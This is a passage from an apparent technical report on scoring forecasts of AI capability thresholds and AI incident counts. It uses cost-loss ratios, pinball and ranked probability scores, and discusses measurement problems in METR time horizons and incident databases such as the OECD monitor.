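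A government office that reviews OpenAI's safety reports might be able to hire a specialist for each category in advance for $400,000. If it didn't and the risk level rose, it would have to pay contractors $1 million, so its θ is 0.4. Following the median, it would have failed to hire for the weapons category and lost $600,000 more than it needed to, while following the constant 50% would have cost it nothing extra. If specialists cost $550,000, θ is 0.55 and the median does better. It leads to one miss, with a regret of $450,000, while the constant leads to three, with a total regret of $1.35 million. The two forecasts nearly tie on the Brier score because it averages over these two kinds of user. For an office with θ below 0.3 or above 0.65, the choice of forecast made no difference.

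The forecast for the weapons category was low because many forecasters argued that truly novel threats would be hard for a model to produce, and underestimated the help that models could give to novices. Epoch AI thinks they were right about novel threats. But OpenAI's definition of High could be met either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat, so the help to novices was enough for a Yes.

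Three questions are weak evidence of who forecasts better, though. Even if the median's probabilities had been exactly right and the three outcomes independent, the constant 50% forecast would have had the better Brier score in about 40% of cases. The outcomes also had much in common, since all three concerned one company in one year.

A bigger problem is that every event on the list happened. A forecaster who always said 100% would have had a perfect score at every θ and under every proper scoring rule. Someone who followed that forecaster would have bought a precaution even when it cost 90% of the loss it prevented, and these questions include no false alarms that would show how wasteful that can be.

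The survey's benchmark questions include one threshold that AI systems did not cross, if we read each median as the score that the best system had a 50% chance of reaching. Systems crossed the other four, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, was 80.9%, below the median of 88%. The "always 100%" forecaster gets a false alarm on that question at every θ. Across all five questions, it does worse than a constant 50% forecast for users with θ above 0.8, better for those between 0.5 and 0.8, and the same for those below 0.5.

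Users with a very low θ need more than median forecasts. At θ = 0.1, they need the score that a forecaster gives a 10% chance of being exceeded, which is the top of a central 80% interval. Some participants gave 80% intervals, but only 70% of those for the hacking benchmark Cybench contained the outcome.

### Experts and superforecasters in a tournament

The same arithmetic shows a difference between two groups that general accuracy scores barely distinguish. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Four of the questions that have since resolved are about AI abilities. Three are about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The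 Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome. The last column follows from those probabilities if each outcome counts as a threshold that AI systems crossed.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | θ at which only the experts' forecast leads to action |
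|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.093 to 0.214 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.072 to 0.25 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.201 to 0.435 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.023 to 0.086 |

The experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. But a user for whom a precaution costs 1% of the loss (θ = 0.01) would have prepared for all four outcomes on either group's advice. At θ = 0.05, a user following the superforecasters would have missed only the Olympiad result, while one following the experts would have missed nothing. At θ = 0.15, the superforecasters' user misses three outcomes and the experts' user misses one. At 0.3 the counts are four and three, and from 0.435 upwards both users miss all four. The choice of group therefore matters only for users with θ between 0.023 and 0.435, and the experts'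 forecasts are better throughout that range.

That comparison favours the experts because it covers only outcomes that happened, and the experts gave a higher probability to every one. A fair test would also include milestones that AI systems failed to reach. At θ = 0.15 a miss scores 0.85 and a false alarm 0.15, so twelve extra false alarms would cancel the experts' advantage of two fewer misses. At θ = 0.05, nineteen would cancel an advantage of one fewer miss.

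The tournament's questions on climate technology suggest what such false alarms could look like. Experts expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts again forecast more progress than the superforecasters, which this time made them less accurate. Over all 38 resolved questions, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. An evaluator deciding whom to trust about dangerous AI capabilities at a low θ would learn little from the overall result, because it combines a few serious misses with many easy questions.

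### Forecasts of dates

Many decisions depend on when a threshold will be crossed. Suppose a health agency wants laboratories ready to screen orders of dangerous genetic material by the time AI systems can help novices make weapons. Every month of readiness before the crossing costs it a in idle capacity, and every month of delay after the crossing costs b in added risk. If it is ready at date x and the crossing comes at date y, its loss is

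a(y − x) if it is early, and b(x − y) if it is late

Let a be the monthly cost of idle capacity before the crossing and b the monthly cost of delay after it. Postponing readiness by one month saves a if the crossing is still to come and costs b if it has already happened, so the agency should be ready by the date at which the forecast probability of a crossing reaches a/(a + b). If idle capacity costs $1 million a month and delay costs $9 million, that is the date at which the forecast gives a 10% chance that the crossing has happened. Dividing the agency's loss by a + b gives the asymmetric linear score that Ehm and colleagues describe as the most prominent one for quantiles.

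This is the two-action rule, applied month by month. Each month the agency is either ready or not, and its cost-loss ratio is a/(a + b). The total loss is a + b times the sum of the monthly elementary scores. Ehm and colleagues prove that every score suited to quantiles can be built from elementary scores in this way. An evaluator can total the monthly scores up to any cut-off date without waiting for the threshold to be crossed.

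The cost of a month's error can change over time. If months in 2028 matter twice as much as months in 2026, for both early and late errors, the same quantile is still the best choice. If the laboratories take six months to equip, the agency has to start six months before the date at that quantile.

The choice of quantile can move a plan by years. In early 2025, a group of 284 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that an open-source AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by February 2025, a 50% chance by April 2026 and a 75% chance by March 2028. Someone for whom being a month late costs three times as much as being ready a month early should have planned to be ready by February 2025. If being early cost three times as much as being late, they should have planned for March 2028.

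A best-guess date alone doesn't let users make this adjustment. In July 2025 Metaculus opened a question on when OpenAI would first report a system at the High level for biological and chemical risks. The only forecaster put the date at 14 April 2026, but OpenAI gave its ChatGPT Agent that classification that same July. If the health agency had planned for April, it would have been nine months late, at a cost of $81 million. Being nine months early would have cost $9 million.

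Forecasters often estimate dates by extending a trend, and the resulting ranges can be too narrow for users who need to know how early a crossing could come. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithm of METR's time horizons and extends it to estimate when they will reach a skilled worker's day, week, month and year. It calculates a range for each date by resampling the AI models 10,000 times. The ranges reflect variation among the models, but not the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. If including that uncertainty widened the ranges on both sides, the date by which a crossing has a 10% chance of happening would be earlier, and a cautious user who relied on the published range would start preparing too late.

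### When it is unclear whether the threshold was crossed

All these scores need a y that is either 1 or 0, which is harder to determine for capability thresholds than for rain. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework behind the AI Digest questions. The new version tracked biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. By then, Binksmith and colleagues had marked the cybersecurity and autonomy questions Yes, and they expected to leave the persuasion and weapons questions unresolved, but the survey later counted the weapons question as a Yes.

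The ranking of the forecasts depends on that decision. The median forecast easily beats the constant without the weapons category, with an average Brier score of 0.141 against 0.25, but narrowly loses when the category is included. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category and not raised its level, the median would again have won, by 0.233 to 0.25. The Metaculus forecast on the same weapons question was at one point 10%, which scores 0.81 if the answer is Yes and is excluded from the average if the question goes unresolved.

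Leaving out unresolved questions changes which forecast scores best. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a developer's models cross a threshold, and the developer drops the category in half of the cases where they do and never otherwise. The question then resolves Yes 20% of the time, resolves No 60% of the time, and goes unresolved 20% of the time. A forecaster scored only on resolved questions does best by saying 25%. A user with θ = 0.3 who relied on that forecast would wrongly do nothing, because the actual probability is 40%. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion because its models had crossed or would cross the threshold, but the question's wording would not have prevented this distortion if it had.

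Survey participants forecast what OpenAI would report, and OpenAI grades its own models. Their forecast suits the office that reviews the company's reports, but the health agency cares about the ability itself and needs to adjust the forecast. If forecasters expect a developer to announce only half of the real crossings, a 30% chance of an announcement implies a 60% chance of a crossing. Some participants did lower their forecasts because they thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report higher risks. A developer may also announce a crossing before it is sure of one. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High because it believed there was a risk of the system meaningfully helping novices, which is weaker than a finding that the system could do so.

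Benchmark results depend on who runs the test and when. OpenAI's own evaluation of its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gave about 25%, while the best result in Epoch AI's evaluations was about 18.7%, so the answer to a question about reaching 20% would have depended on which evaluation was used. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, students complete 72.4% of the tasks on average. Epoch AI first reported the best AI score for 2025 as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. That correction alone would have changed the outcome of "AI reaches the human average" from No to Yes and raised the Brier score of a 30% forecast from 0.09 to 0.49. Most of the tasks had also changed during the year, so the human average came from a different version of the test.

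The wording of a question can matter just as much. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the tournament counted the event as having happened. The Metaculus question required an open-source system, and in September its forecasters still didn't expect one to reach that level until August 2026.

Forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other measure, and it has changed repeatedly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses data covering 228 software tasks. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, with more tasks and different software, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The new estimates were mostly within the old margins of error. But by March 2026, METR had also corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent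 models by up to 20%. A model first measured at ten hours could therefore fall to eight, which would change the answer to a question about whether it had reached nine.

The change of version also affects forecasts that extend a trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions. Where one system's horizon was double another's on the old test, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. If horizons doubled every seven months on the old test, going from one hour to sixteen would take four doublings, or 28 months. On the new test the same rise would take about 23 months, so a forecast of "within 25 months" could be wrong on the old version and right on the new one. With only seven systems, the estimate of how much the new test stretches the gaps between systems is rough. Its 95% interval runs from almost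 no stretch to nearly twice the estimated stretch. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

A threshold can also lie beyond what a test can measure. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately. A month later METR described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solved most of it. If a model passes 24 hours and METR can say only that its horizon is very long, the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as a Yes.

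Cotra also made ten forecasts about practical tasks, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. When Planned Obsolescence scored them early, in August 2026, it called two unclear: whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party, and whether it could write a publishable mathematics paper. AI agents had found the proofs for such a paper but perhaps could not explain them well enough. A forecast of 80% or 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the likelier outcome happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the two unclear cases could shift the average over ten questions by 0.12. That is about the difference between a good forecaster and a mediocre one. Unlike the three resolved risk-level questions, this set includes events that may well not happen, such as an AI planning a wedding for a hundred guests, so it can penalise a forecaster who always says 100%.

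Adding questions may add little evidence if their answers depend on the same measurements. Costa audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found that 73% of the substantive measurements came from METR's time-horizon programme. Only seven systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them, so there is very little data behind forecasts that link the two. Ten questions about time horizons share the same tasks and modelling choices, and one correction by METR could change all ten answers at once. An evaluator who treats them as ten separate tests will be too confident about which forecaster is better.

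Question writers can prevent some of these disputes by specifying the version of the test, who must run it, how many attempts count, and what happens if a developer drops a category. For questions that are already open, the evaluator can report the scores under each defensible answer. In the AI Digest survey, the median has a better Brier score than the constant forecast if the weapons category is excluded and a worse one if it is included. The disputed answer changes the comparison only for users with θ between 0.3 and 0.5, for whom the two forecasts tie without the category and the constant scores better with it. Those users can judge whether OpenAI's report was the event they needed to prepare for.

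## Scoring forecasts of incident counts

The number of AI incidents in a year can differ from the forecast by a little or a lot, whereas an AI system either crosses a capability threshold or doesn't. Decisions that depend on an incident count are usually about how much of something to pay for. An agency that investigates AI incidents, for example, must set its staff budget before the year begins. If it funds too few investigators, some incidents go unexamined, and if too many, some investigators sit idle.

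### How many investigators to fund

Suppose that one investigator handles one incident a month, that each incident nobody handles costs c_u, and that each idle place costs c_o. If the agency funds k places and N incidents arrive, its loss is

c_u(N − k) if N is above k, and c_o(k − N) if N is below k

Adding one more place to k places saves c_u if more than k incidents arrive and wastes c_o otherwise. The best number of places is therefore the smallest k for which P(N ≤ k) is at least c_u/(c_u + c_o). This is a quantile of the forecast, as was the best date for the health agency's laboratories. If an unhandled incident costs four times as much as an idle place, the fraction is 4/5, and the agency should fund the fewest places that give it at least an 80% chance of handling every incident.

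The median is the right number only if a staff shortage is as bad as an equal surplus of idle staff. When a shortage is worse, a forecaster who must give the agency one staffing number should deliberately give one above her median. She will then look biased under any score that treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

Dividing the loss by c_u + c_o, and writing α for c_u/(c_u + c_o), gives the same asymmetric linear score as for dates, also called the pinball loss:

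S(x, y) = α(y − x) if the forecast x is too low, and (1 − α)(x − y) if it is too high

A forecaster gets the lowest expected pinball loss by reporting her α-quantile, but she has to know α in advance. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price to show what happens when forecasters don't know how they will be scored. One forecaster knew the true process and always gave the mean. She lost narrowly on absolute error to a "pessimist" who said 0.05 every day, and on relative error to an "optimist" who said 5 every day. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast should either announce the score beforehand or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

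Percentage errors, which businesses often use, are a poor choice for incident counts. If 4 and 16 incidents are equally likely, a forecast of 4 has an average percentage error of 38%, while a forecast of 10 has one of 94%. Forecasters therefore get better scores by going low, although an agency with α = 0.8 should fund 16 places. The percentage error is also undefined in a month without incidents.

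The pinball loss assumes that the twentieth unhandled incident costs as much as the first. If a backlog makes every case worse, the linex loss may fit better. Lee credits it to Varian and gives it as

L = exp(ae) − ae − 1, where e = y − x

When a is positive, the loss grows exponentially when the forecast is too low and roughly linearly when it is too high. If a = 0.2, the loss from being 5 places short is about twice the loss from having 5 too many, and the loss from being 20 short is about 16 times the loss from having 20 too many. The best forecast is (1/a) × ln E[exp(aN)], which is also the formula for the risk-averse developer's certainty equivalent. It depends heavily on the probability of very large counts, the part of a forecast that past data supports least.

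### Staffing for deepfakes

The deepfake projections of Abraham and colleagues show how much the choice of loss can matter. ARIMA projected 8.8 incidents a month, Prophet 16.4 and the Gaussian process 2.6. Suppose that 12 incidents occur in a month, which is close to the monthly average of 13.2 deepfake incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded from February to September 2025. Suppose also that an unhandled incident costs four times as much as an idle place.

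Each 80% quantile below comes from a normal distribution fitted to the forecast's published 95% interval. A cost of 1 is the cost of leaving one place idle for a month.

| Model | Absolute error | Cost if staffed to the point forecast | 80% quantile | Cost if staffed to the 80% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 3.2 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Prophet | 4.4 | 4.4 | 18.3 | 6.3 |
| Gaussian process | 9.4 | 37.6 | 3.9 | 32.4 |

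ARIMA has the smallest absolute error. But an agency that funded the projected number of places would have paid almost three times as much with ARIMA as with Prophet, because ARIMA's projection was too low and left cases unhandled. An agency that believed ARIMA's forecast would have funded 10.3 places rather than the projected 8.8, and when the models are compared this way, their costs are nearly equal.

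Prophet has the smaller absolute error if more than 12.6 incidents occur. Staffing to its point forecast costs the agency less if more than 10.3 occur, and staffing to its 80% quantile costs less if more than 11.9 occur. All three comparisons therefore have the same winner unless the count is between 10.3 and 12.6.

The near tie also depends on whether each "95% CI" covers the average month or any single month, which Abraham and colleagues do not state. The fit they report for the ARIMA model implies that its predictions typically missed a single month's count by about 2.7 incidents, so an interval for one month would run from about 3 to 14, not from 5 to 12. Even that is probably too narrow, because the model covers more than eight years and the database recorded almost no deepfakes in the first five. If nearly all the error came from the last 43 months, the typical miss in those months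 was about 4.2 incidents. The table below uses the same spread for both models because no comparable figure exists for Prophet.

| Spread of single months | ARIMA, places funded | ARIMA, cost | Prophet, places funded | Prophet, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the published intervals | 10.3 | 6.8 | 18.3 | 6.3 |
| 2.7 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 18.7 | 6.7 |
| 4.2 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 7.9 |

With a realistic spread, ARIMA wins clearly. Its central forecast is no better than before, but a user who accounts for its uncertainty hires more people.

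An agency that gave the three models equal weight could combine their distributions instead of planning on their average forecast of 9.3. Based on the published intervals, 9.3 is at about the 54% point of the combined forecast, so it suits an agency for which an unhandled incident costs only slightly more than an idle place. An agency for which it costs four times as much would plan on the 80% point, which is 15.8. If 12 incidents occur, funding 15.8 places costs that agency 3.8, compared with 10.8 for funding 9.3. Averaging the point forecasts hides the one-in-three weight on Prophet's much higher numbers, which an agency with costly shortages needs to plan for.

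### Scoring the whole distribution

When many agencies with different costs use the same forecast, an evaluator can score the whole distribution. For counts, the usual choice is the ranked probability score:

RPS(F, y) = Σ (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the CRPS for whole-number counts, a sum of Brier scores over every cut-off k. It is also twice the average pinball loss over all values of α from 0 to 1. It therefore ranks forecasts by their average cost to agencies whose values of α are spread evenly, just as the Brier score averages over users with evenly spread cost-loss ratios. In the deepfake example, the normal approximations score 2.2 for ARIMA, 3.2 for Prophet and 8.5 for the Gaussian process. ARIMA has the lowest average cost across agencies, although the agency with α = 0.8 does very slightly better with Prophet.

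Some users care only about high counts. Suppose an agency's permanent staff can handle 15 incidents a month, and it needs a forecast only to decide how much outside help to reserve. A threshold-weighted score multiplies each term of the sum by a weight w(k), which here is 0 for k below 15 and 1 otherwise. If 12 incidents occur, ARIMA scores almost 0 and Prophet scores 1.1, because Prophet's forecast put more probability on counts above 15. If 20 occur, ARIMA scores 5.0 and Prophet 2.0. The weighted score is still proper because each of its terms is proper.

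Scoring forecasts only in months with more than 15 incidents would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who predicted 25 incidents every month would do well in those months, and the evaluator would discard the false alarms in the others. The AI Digest questions on risk levels had the same defect, because all the questions that resolved did so as Yes.

#### Counts that come in clusters

The simplest model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that incidents occur independently at a steady rate, so the variance equals the mean. Real incident counts are usually overdispersed, meaning that their variance exceeds their mean, because a new tool or famous case can set off many more incidents. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents varied nearly twice as much as a Poisson model allowed, even after the model accounted for growth over time, the spread of deepfake software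 and public attention.

The negative binomial distribution handles this with one extra parameter, d, which makes the variance μ + dμ² when the mean is μ. The table compares a Poisson forecast with a negative binomial forecast that has d = 0.5. Both have a mean of 10.

| | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 10 | 60 |
| Median | 10 | 8 |
| 80% quantile | 13 | 15 |
| 95% quantile | 15 | 25 |
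| Chance of more than 20 incidents | 0.2% | 9.8% |

If an agency relies on the Poisson forecast when the negative binomial forecast is right, the cost of the mistake depends on α. At α = 0.8, the agency funds 13 places instead of 15, which raises its average cost by less than 4%. At α = 0.95, where an unhandled incident costs 19 times as much as an idle place, its average cost rises by about 60%. The choice of forecast matters even more under a linex loss with a = 0.2. The agency would fund about 11 places based on the Poisson forecast, but under the negative binomial forecast its expected loss is infinite however many places it funds. Since the harm from a backlog has some limit, an evaluator should use the linex loss only over the range where it is believable that harm grows exponentially.

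The value of d has to be fitted for forecasting. Abraham and colleagues set theirs at 1.5 because that suited their later search for abrupt changes in risk, although 0.5 fitted the counts better. With a mean of 10, a value of 1.5 would imply a variance of 160 instead of 60, and a cautious agency would hire far too many people.

Forecasting methods built for smooth data can produce negative counts. Abraham and colleagues' ARIMA forecast for self-driving cars was 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) reports the same problem in forecasts of how often people would mention or exploit particular software flaws. ARIMA-family models sometimes predicted negative numbers after a spike, and their intervals could span many orders of magnitude. Poisson models gave more plausible results, but they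 also performed poorly with only 10 to 30 days of data.

### When a few incidents do most of the harm

So far we have assumed that every incident requires the same work and does the same harm. An agency that funds investigators should forecast hours of work, which can be distributed very differently from incidents. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates an authority that receives an average of 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. Under its assumptions about the work each kind requires, the 5 expert reports take about as much effort as the 25 from users. A forecaster who predicted the total of 42 correctly, but expected 29 reports from users and only 1 from an expert, would have left the agency with about a quarter less capacity than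 it needed.

Harm may be even more concentrated. Cebrian and colleagues draw the damage behind expert reports from a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5, in which the worst 1% of cases account for 22% of all damage and the worst 10% for 46%. They chose this distribution to resemble patterns in earlier studies, so it does not measure actual AI harm. If actual damage follows this distribution, its variance is infinite and squared error has no finite expected value to estimate.

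An evaluator can give each incident a severity weight and score forecasts of the weighted total, but the weights should come from the decision. For example, they could be hours of investigation for a staffing budget or expected claims for a compensation fund. Abraham and colleagues tried weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 on 75 self-driving incidents. The plain count was flat, while the weighted total rose at a rate that was not quite statistically significant. But the severity ratings concerned national security, and no incident received the top rating, not even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of 2018. If these two had received a weight of 50, they would have made up more than a third of the weighted total. The evaluator should fix the weights before the outcomes are known.

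Some agencies may want a forecast of the harm in a very bad year. Banks often use the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, called conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting proves that no scoring function makes this average the best answer for every forecaster, so an evaluator cannot rank forecasts that report only this average. The agency can ask for the 95% quantile instead, or for the whole distribution of harm.

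### Projections to 2030

The longest published projection of AI incidents also comes from Cebrian and colleagues. They took monthly counts of incidents and hazards from the OECD monitor for January 2018 to October 2024. The counts averaged about 20 a month in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. Using exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent months more weight, they drew three scenarios for 2030:

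| Scenario | Incidents and hazards a month by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Unchecked adoption of AI | More than 2,500 |
| Moderate growth under some regulation | About 1,000 |
| Strong oversight | Possibly below the 2024 level |

The monitor's running total gives a rough idea of what has happened since. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries around May 2026, and the OECD listed about 19,660 on 5 December. The total therefore grew by roughly 700 to 800 a month, which is between the late-2023 level and the early-2024 peak. The OECD's figure on 2 December was 19,565, so the total rose by 95 in three days. That is a rate of about 950 a month, but three days are far too few to judge by.

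A pace of 700 to 800 a month in 2026 fits all three scenarios, because it could be on its way to 1,000, the start of a faster rise, or a peak before a decline. Cebrian and colleagues also gave the scenarios no probabilities, so nobody will be able to score them properly in 2030 either. A cautious agency needs to know whether the chance of 2,500 a month is 20% or 1%, because the 80% quantile reaches 2,500 only if the chance is 20%.

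If the monitor had added 500 entries a month from late 2023 to May 2026, those entries alone would have totaled about 15,000, more than the 14,530 it then listed for all years. Either the monthly number fell well below 500 for part of that time, or the OECD removed or merged older entries. A forecaster who extended the 2024 series could therefore be wrong because what the count measures has changed. Forecasting questions that use such a source should state the date on which the count will be read.

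### What a recorded count measures

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a database: someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it, and then the report must reach the database and meet its definition of an incident. If 80% of the cases reaching each filter passed it, only 26% of cases would appear in the database. If the pass rate at one filter then rose to 90%, the count would rise by an eighth without any change in actual harm.

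The count also depends on exposure, meaning how much people use a system. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies tested self-driving cars over 23.4 million miles in California, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents hardly changed over the period while the number per mile fell, although the fall was not statistically significant. Deepfake incidents reached 13.2 a month in 2025, the highest in the data, but were close to the historical average relative to the popularity of deepfake software. That comparison uses stars on the code-sharing site GitHub to measure popularity, which is a weak measure of how many people use the software to deceive.

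Incident reports can arrive late. Since 2021, half of the deepfake incidents have entered the database within a day and nearly 98% within four months, but the average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues correct for missing reports by multiplying the latest monthly counts by up to five. An evaluator who scores forecasts while the counts are incomplete will favour low ones. If a month's count rises from 12 to 15 as late reports arrive, ARIMA's deepfake forecast has a smaller absolute error than Prophet's on the first count (3.2 against 4.4) but a much larger one on the second (6.2 against 1.4).

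Forecasting new entries also partly means forecasting what the database's editors will choose to work on. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026, ending with incident 1470. By September, the *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed incident 1697, so the pace had risen from 36 a month to around 50. Some of that rise came from editors working through older material. The AI Incident Database (2026) noted that the batch for May to July included a cluster of reports from Kosovo and a number of earlier chatbot harms, and warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

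The OECD monitor's automatic collection creates other errors. It groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count a story that returns to the news a week later as a second incident. Its counts also depend on which topics the media cover, and these change over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore tracks each of 14 themes as a share of coverage, and finds that some gained attention while others lost it. The web page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

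Counts for a single type of incident depend on how well someone has sorted the entries. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly security flaws, into 20 categories, and then checked samples by hand. In the best categories, 93% of the incidents belonged there. In the worst, which covers attacks on the databases that language models search, only 13% did. An evaluator can correct a count if she knows this share, called precision, and the share of true cases that the sorting finds, called recall:

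estimated true count = recorded count × precision / recall

If a category contains 100 incidents, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%, the corrected estimate is 100 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 160. For 16 of the 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of recall among incidents from news reports, so the corrections for those categories are based mostly on assumptions.

#### The test against California's collision reports

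Self-driving cars are a rare case where an incident database can be checked against better data. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, so one explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database counts by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

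The two series moved in opposite directions after the company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the number of incidents in the database rose because the press was covering the story. An agency that staffed according to the database would have been hiring collision investigators while collisions were falling.

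The test is somewhat unfair because the database also includes incidents from outside California and incidents involving Teslas under human supervision, which explains some of the mismatch. But forecasters who use the database as a guide to harm from self-driving cars are relying on this same mixture, and a good score for forecasting its counts is weak evidence that they would forecast collisions well.

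### Reported or actual incidents

Whether these distortions matter depends on the decision. An agency that must open a file for every report it receives should score forecasts against the number of reports. If a burst of news coverage doubles the reports, it also doubles the agency's work, and a forecaster who foresaw the coverage deserves credit. An agency deciding whether a technology needs stricter rules needs to know the amount of actual harm, and a regulator judging whether a product has become safer needs to know the harm per use.

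These can make the same problem look very different. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and an AI system encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
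| Separate individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

A forecast of tenfold growth in this harm would have been nearly right for the OECD entries and badly wrong for the conversations. The share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, so by that measure the systems became safer. These estimates are rough because they assume that the figures OpenAI published for ChatGPT also hold for other chatbots. The entries also differ greatly in scale, which a count doesn't show. Two of the 12 entries in the AI Incident Database describe patterns affecting thousands of people and account for nearly all the harm in that row.

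When a decision depends on actual incidents but only recorded ones are available, forecasts can still be ranked correctly if the recorded share stays constant. For example, if a database is known to capture half of all incidents, doubling the forecasts and the recorded count doubles every pinball loss and leaves the ranking unchanged. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar point about trends, in which stable biases cancel out.

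The ranking can reverse if the share of incidents that the database records changes. Suppose there are 20 incidents a month, of which the database records 10. Dora forecasts a rise to 36 incidents, and Emil forecasts that there will still be 20. Dora is right, but newspapers lose interest and the database records only a third of the incidents, or 12. An evaluator who assumes that the share is still one half converts Dora's forecast to 18 recorded incidents and Emil's to 10. Emil appears to be off by 2 and Dora by 6, although an agency that followed Emil would have left 16 incidents unhandled. The evaluator can guard against this by calculating the scores under several plausible shares and reporting whether the ranking changes.

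Hiring can also affect the count, because an agency with more investigators will probably discover more incidents. A forecast that led the agency to hire could seem to come true for that reason alone. Counting only incidents that outsiders report avoids most of the problem, but the agency's choices can still influence who reports. Cebrian and colleagues warn that an authority that always deals with expert reports first may discourage ordinary users from reporting.

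The agency also has to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, including whether to count a recurring failure once or many times and how to count harm from one model when the harm is spread over many people. For a staffing decision, the natural unit is whatever requires a separate investigation. One investigator may be enough for a thousand identical chatbot failures, but if a thousand people claim compensation, each claim needs its own decision.

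Mandatory reports would be a better basis for scoring forecasts than press reports. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and California already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires anyone to publish the reports. An agency that receives them can score forecasts of its own workload, but outside forecasters will have no recent counts to learn from unless the agency publishes monthly totals.

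## When a different loss function changes the ranking

The deepfake models swapped ranks when the agency's costs changed, and so did the two forecasts in the AI Digest comparison, even though every score was proper. Patton (2014) explains such reversals in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* by proving that they cannot happen under certain conditions.

### Patton's conditions

A loss function is consistent for the mean if a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting her mean. Squared error is consistent for the mean, but so are infinitely many other loss functions, including lopsided ones. Quantiles have their own consistent losses, and for whole distributions the counterpart is a proper scoring rule. Patton compares two forecasters under three conditions:

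1. One forecaster knows everything the other knows, and the extra knowledge sometimes changes the best forecast.
2. Neither forecast contains estimation error, which arises when a forecaster has to work out a model's parameters from limited data.
3. Both models are correctly specified, meaning that each can give the right answer for what its user knows.

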